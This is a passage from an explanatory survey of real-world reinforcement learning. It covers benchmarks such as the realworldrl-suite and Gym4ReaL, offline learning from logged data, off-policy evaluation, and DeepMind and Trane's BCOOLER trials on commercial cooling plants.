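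This suggests that earlier experience can make up for scarce data even when the body has changed. But the scores are not comparable with D4PG's, because Rajeswar and colleagues replaced the original sensors with camera images, which removed the sensor noise, and their settings include no stuck or dropped sensors. The method's first stage also needs a simulation or a safe place to explore.

Google Research's *Real-World Reinforcement Learning (RWRL) Challenge Framework* (2020) is the suite's public repository. A record from March 2025 dates its last change to 11 August 2020, the day before Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold announced the suite and said they hoped to add more varied tasks. The record lists 352 bookmarks and 29 copies made by users, while SourcePulse's *realworldrl_suite* page lists 364 bookmarks. DeepMind (2020) also included the suite's tasks in RL Unplugged, a collection of logged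 data for offline RL.

Newer benchmarks have moved closer to particular applications. Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, object that the realworldrl-suite and similar projects imitate real-world difficulties in virtual environments without addressing real problems directly. Their suite simulates six applications, including a dam, a lift, a small power grid and currency trading. Standard RL algorithms often beat simple rules on these tasks. But Gym4ReaL is still a simulation, and they label only the trading task as partially observable or changing over time, so for the problems in this section it complements the older suite rather than replacing it.

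Tests on physical equipment remain slow. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), ten million training steps took more than eight days with real-world visual input and about 19 days on the fully real system, which also had real actuators. Real visual input alone made the agents perform substantially worse.

### Would solving the challenges be enough?

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote that an approach that addressed their nine challenges would be "readily deployable in a large number of real world problems". There is a reason to doubt this, because they also wrote that RL is held back by obstacles outside the nine, such as recognising which problems suit RL and building tools for people who know little about it.

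Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world*, extended the list to 18 challenges. They count partial observability, non-stationarity and randomness separately, while accepting that one can cause another. The separation is useful in practice because the remedies differ. Memory can help an agent infer hidden scale, but it cannot help it predict a truly random event. They also added stability, meaning that an agent keeps behaving as intended indefinitely after deployment. They found no work that directly addressed this for real-world RL, and no method that tackled numerous challenges at once.

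Their main objection is that readiness depends on the application as well as the algorithm. They use the term "operation space" for all the situations a system must handle before its operator would call it a success. A research prototype usually covers only part of that space, and some situations remain unknown until the system is running. A robot hand that solves a Rubik's Cube has a small operation space, which training in simulation can cover, while a self-driving car has a vast one.

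The successes that Garau-Luis and colleagues describe fit this account. Google's Loon project used RL to keep balloons near their base stations, a task made simpler because a balloon does not change the wind. Facebook used RL to decide when to send notifications, with data from millions of users. Both companies had favourable problems and could use RL without a general solution to all nine challenges.

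Simulated benchmarks can also hide work that a real system requires. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) use case studies of real robots to discuss problems that mainstream RL research often overlooks, such as resetting the robot between episodes. A simulator automatically puts a fallen humanoid back on its feet before every episode, while a real robot has to get up by itself or wait for someone to lift it.

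Gazi and colleagues question whether deployment is a single event. They focus on systems that interact with people, where data is scarce and conditions change enough to require a redesign. One of their examples is HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that uses RL to decide when to suggest a walk. Its developers have deployed it four times, once with sedentary adults, twice with people who had high blood pressure, and then once with people who had obesity. They revised the system along the way and have been preparing a fifth deployment.

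Changes of this kind go beyond the drift in the realworldrl-suite, which changes a parameter such as the length of a pole but keeps the sensors, actions and goal the same. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest that new sensors and actions could be added to their list. For now, people would still have to redesign an agent that had mastered every level of the benchmark when a health programme added a new treatment or a factory fitted a new part.

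## Learning from logged data, and a trial on real cooling plants

The safest experience for a program to learn from is what a real system's existing controller has already recorded. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that most large systems have plenty of logs, while their owners tolerate little or no exploration. Offline RL uses only such logs, so the program takes no risks on the system while it trains. If the first policy is good, the program will make fewer dangerous mistakes once it takes control.

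### The training loop and the first policy

In 2019 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues described a loop for replacing an existing controller (a person or a machine), which they call the behaviour policy, π_B.

1. Collect logs, D_B, from the behaviour policy.
2. Train a first policy, π₀, on those logs.
3. Run π₀ on the system and log what happens.
4. Train the next policy, π₁, on the new logs, with older data mixed in if it helps, and repeat.

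Only the first policy comes entirely from someone else's data. Its quality often decides whether the loop continues, because owners usually set a minimum performance before they give a program access. The researchers therefore propose measuring the "warm-start" performance of a learning algorithm:

J^start = R(Train(D_B)),

which is the return of the policy that the algorithm produces from the logs alone. Suppose the server room's old controller earns −40 a day and the owner will accept nothing below −45. An algorithm whose first policy earns −60 never reaches step 3, however well it would have learned later. The researchers suggest repeating the measurement with logs of different sizes and from better and worse controllers.

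### Why ordinary RL fails on fixed logs

Many RL algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A common method moves each estimate toward

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in the next state.

The maximum causes trouble when some of those actions are missing from the logs. Suppose the old controller always ran the pump fast on hot afternoons. The logs include the slow setting only in cool weather, when it incurred little penalty, so the program might estimate −5 for slow on a hot afternoon and −20 for fast. The true value of slow is −60, because the room overheats. The program takes −5 as the maximum, learns to choose slow, and carries the error into its estimates for earlier hours.

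A program learning on the system would try the slow setting, overheat the room and correct its guess, but a program learning from fixed logs has no way to make that correction. Algorithms such as D4PG can therefore struggle offline. Although they routinely learn from stored data, they normally keep adding new experience to it.

*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) shows that an RL algorithm can do much worse when it learns only from logs than when it trains in a simulator. Its comparison includes nine sets of logs from simulated walking and running bodies, scored so that 100 is roughly the level SAC, a popular RL algorithm, reaches after full training in the simulator. When SAC had only the logs, its average score was 10. Copying the logged actions scored 51, and an improved version of an offline algorithm called Critic Regularized Regression (CRR)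 scored 78.

Offline algorithms mostly avoid the problem by staying close to the logged behaviour. Some allow only actions that the data support. CRR imitates only the logged actions that it estimates to be better than what the policy would do on average. Others learn a model of the system and plan with it.

### Judging a policy before running it

An operator also wants to know whether a new policy is better than the old one before running it. Off-policy evaluation tries to answer this from the logs. The simplest method, importance sampling, gives each logged episode a weight:

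w = product over all steps of π(a | s) / π_B(a | s).

The estimate for the new policy, π, is the average of each episode's return multiplied by its weight. Episodes that the new policy would produce more often than the old one get larger weights.

Suppose the old policy picks a certain action with probability 0.1 and the new one picks it with probability 0.9. The weight is 9 for a single step and 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, for ten such steps in a row. The new policy would produce that run in 35% of its episodes, but the old one would produce it only once in ten billion episodes. The method is correct on average, but it is useless with any realistic amount of data because the logs will almost certainly not contain such a run, and if they did, that one episode would outweigh all the others.

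If the old controller follows fixed rules, the probability of many actions is zero and the weight is undefined. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list alternatives, such as learning a model of the system and testing the policy in it, or combining a model with importance sampling. Evaluation also gets harder, they note, the more the new policy differs from the old one, so the policies with the largest potential improvement are often the hardest to check.

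### The offline experiment

For the second paper, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues generated logs with three DMPO agents per task, which they saved at about 75% of their final performance. They then trained CRR and an offline version of D4PG on three amounts of data, without any of the suite's added difficulties:

| Task | Small (episodes) | Medium | Large | Result with CRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 100 | 200 | 500 | Failed |
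| Walker | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | Decent |
| Four-legged robot | 100 | 200 | 500 | Decent |
| Humanoid | 4,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 | Failed |

D4PG failed on every task. (Both the preprint and the journal version once attribute the CRR results to "ABM", a different offline algorithm, but the figure captions and the rest of the text name CRR.)

The researchers also made logs under the Easy combined setting, using the large amount of data. DMPO performed so badly on the humanoid that its logs were not worth using. On the other three tasks, D4PG failed again, and CRR learned something only on the four-legged robot, where it still performed well below the best.

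D4PG's failure is good evidence that an ordinary algorithm needs changes before it can learn from logs. The paper's other conclusion, that offline algorithms "can deal with even small amounts of data", has much weaker support. The researchers chose dataset sizes of about four times the number of episodes an agent needs to learn online, so even the small sets may have held more than enough data. They suggest this themselves, because the amount of data made little difference to the results. CRR also failed on cart-pole, the simplest task, at every dataset size. The researchers did not report how well plain copying would have done, so the results do not show how much CRR improves on it.

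### Planning with a model learned from logs

Better evidence for small datasets came from Dulac-Arnold's own next project. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2020), in *Model-Based Offline Planning*, describe a method, MBOP, that trains three kinds of neural network on the logs:

- a model that predicts the next state and reward
- a copy of the behaviour policy
- an estimate of the return over a fixed period after a plan ends

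At every step, the program generates many short sequences of actions. It starts with the copied policy's actions, adds random noise, and blends in its plan from the previous step. The model predicts the return R_n of each sequence, and the program averages the sequences with weights proportional to e^(κR_n). With κ = 1 and two sequences with predicted returns of −5 and −3, the better one gets 88% of the weight. The program carries out the first action of the averaged plan, then plans again. Because the sequences start from the copied policy, they usually stay close to what the logs cover.

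On logs much like those in the earlier experiment, MBOP found near-optimal policies from five episodes for both cart-pole (50 seconds of simulated operation) and the four-legged robot (100 seconds). The walker needed 23 episodes, or about ten minutes. Since five episodes were enough for MBOP on cart-pole, CRR's failure there with 100 episodes was probably not due to a lack of data.

MBOP can also handle new constraints without retraining. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold penalised plans that moved the cart across the middle of its track, and the controller kept the cart on one side while still scoring above 750. A limit on the height of the walker's torso worked less well. The walker stayed within the limit nearly 80% of the time, with a return of 730. These constraints are penalties with hand-chosen weights, so they have the same weakness as the reward mixtures in the section on safety constraints.

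MBOP also did poorly on logs of random behaviour or of many different policies, because a copy of such behaviour is a poor starting point for planning. It cannot adapt when the system itself changes. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold searched for the best settings for each dataset, and left choosing settings from logs alone to later work. They tested MBOP only in simulation, though they planned to try it on robots.

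### Shared datasets and constraints

Dulac-Arnold also co-wrote *RL Unplugged* (Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues, 2020) with 15 others. The paper introduced the dataset collection of the same name. The collection's catalogue page at TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 40 datasets from the realworldrl-suite. They cover the same four bodies, with and without the Easy combined setting, in five sizes from 1% to 100% of the data.

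The collection made offline algorithms easier to compare, but its logs are unlike those of most real systems. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the logs all come from agents that RL researchers trained online. Such agents try many things as they learn, while an industrial controller may do the same thing every day for years. One peer reviewer opposed publication because the tasks were too far from complex industrial applications. The summary of reviews on NeurIPS's *RL Unplugged* (2020) page calls this a valid concern, but the conference accepted the paper.

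Two of Dulac-Arnold's co-authors, Cosmin Paduraru and Daniel Mankowitz, later used the suite to study safety constraints and logged data together. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, start from the problem that a policy can satisfy a cost limit according to the logs and break it in reality, because the estimate is wrong. Their method learns a ratio for each state and action:

w(s, a) = share of time the new policy would spend there / share of the logs spent there.

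An action that makes up 2% of the logs and would make up 6% of the new policy's time gets a ratio, w, of 3. The average of w times the cost then estimates the new policy's cost, without the long products that make importance sampling unreliable. To allow for error, the method shifts weight toward the more costly parts of the data, within a set range, and requires this pessimistic estimate to stay below the limit.

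The researchers first tried COptiDICE on 10,000 small random problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the logs came from a policy with a cost of 0.11, the other methods badly exceeded the limit, while COptiDICE generally met it. Staying close to the logs can therefore be dangerous, since a program that imitates an unsafe controller will copy its unsafe behavior.

On the suite's tasks, they used logs in which 80% of episodes respected the constraints. Plain copying was generally safe but earned little reward. CRR earned much more but did not reliably respect the constraints. COptiDICE also earned much more than copying, and it respected the constraints more reliably than the other methods. As the share of unsafe episodes in the logs grew, every method earned more reward but also violated the constraints more.

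### The cooling trials

All of these logs came from simulations. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials on two real systems. Three people who wrote the second paper took part, although Dulac-Arnold did not. The team from DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems. One site was a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus. The other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

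Their program, BCOOLER, builds on Google's earlier data-centre controller. Every five minutes it reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different starting points, predict energy use and the sensor readings that must stay within limits over the next 15 minutes. Where the networks disagree, the program treats the prediction as uncertain. It discards combinations of settings that might break a limit and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it explores, favouring combinations that look promising but uncertain. It retrains every day on the latest data, much like the loop proposed in 2019.

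The team had no accurate simulator, so they let BCOOLER and Trane's existing rules control each plant on alternate days for three months. They excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared the two systems over hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site.

The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy demand, when there are few ways to run the equipment. Both trials ran while the seasons were changing, so a site with long, hot summers might save less. But Trane had tuned its rules before the trials, so a typical plant might save more.

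The team had less than a year of logs from plants run by Trane's rules. Those rules are deterministic, so many settings hardly ever changed. The networks often learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load alone. Their predictions were accurate on the logs but useless for choosing settings.

To catch this, the team wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, running two chillers at low demand should use more energy than running one. They took a logged situation, changed one setting, and checked whether the prediction moved as expected. The combined score on these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new version. The tests served as off-policy evaluation, but they took a great deal of expert time.

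Cutting the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 helped, but the networks were still wrong about some equipment, such as the condenser pumps. The team then trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, even though they had about ten times as much from the old rules. This seriously weakens the hope that existing logs can replace exploration, because a large log of one unvarying routine may contain less useful information than a few weeks of careful experiments.

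The plants had 59 limits on settings and 24 on sensor readings. BCOOLER could guarantee that it stayed within the limits on settings by never proposing a forbidden setting. It could only predict the sensor readings, and it broke those limits about as often as Trane's rules did. Luo and colleagues had considered penalties for breaking limits, but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the plants.

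The limits were often wrong. Facility managers had never had to write them all down, and the list sometimes ruled out every possible action. In other cases it forbade actions that were routine under the old rules. The team and Trane had to relax the limits together. If BCOOLER found no permitted action, or broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, control returned to the old rules until someone at Trane switched BCOOLER back on.

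### Which challenges arose

Luo and colleagues note that several of their difficulties appear in more general form in the 2019 paper. Seven of the nine challenges clearly arose:

| Challenge | At the cooling plants | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited samples | About 300 data points a day | Fewer inputs, daily retraining |
| 2. Delays | Switching a chiller on or off matters for hours | Hand-written rules for the number of chillers |
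| 3. Many actions | About 10 million combinations of settings | Search only about 100,000 |
| 4. Constraints | 83 limits, some in conflict | Filter actions, revise the limits |
| 5. Hidden and changing conditions | Scale and dirt in the equipment, drifting sensors | Data checks, daily retraining |
| 7. Fast decisions | One minute to choose | The same reduced search |
| 8. Learning from logs | Old rules rarely varied their settings | Train on BCOOLER's own data |

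The reward was simply energy use, so the sixth challenge, unclear goals, appeared mainly as unwritten constraints. Explainability had a small influence. The team predicted energy use over a fixed period partly because managers find that easier to understand than a discount factor. The team also faced a problem outside the nine challenges, which is that in cold weather some plants can cool water without running the chillers' compressors, and this changes the available actions and the limits.

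One episode shows how these challenges interact. A chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the sensor that measured compliance with a 45°F limit. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water that the second sensor measured at exactly 45°F. This saved energy, but if a technician had corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would have exceeded the limit until BCOOLER adapted.

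*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses the trials as its example of RL in commercial cooling, but describes them as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed RL without a public first-hand source, although Luo and colleagues describe their core RL algorithm as similar to the one in that system. BCOOLER looks only 15 minutes ahead and leaves its slowest decision to hand-written rules, so the trials provide little evidence about RL's ability to plan over long periods.

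### Offline RL after the trials

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) tested offline RL on a larger dataset, drawn from human play. It used over a million games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game, most of them played by amateurs. Agents trained offline on these games won more than 90% of matches against an earlier agent that only imitated people, but they were weaker than agents that could practise by playing.

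Later research on constraints includes *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on COptiDICE. Other researchers treat the offline policy as a starting point for further learning, as the 2019 loop did. The title of *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests this interest, and the paper cites work on moving from offline to online learning. It also cites a project that uses online RL to improve a vision-language-action model, a type of robot controller that acts on camera images and written instructions. Logs can supply a first policy for robots and cooling plants, but some of the improvement may still have to come from acting on the real system.
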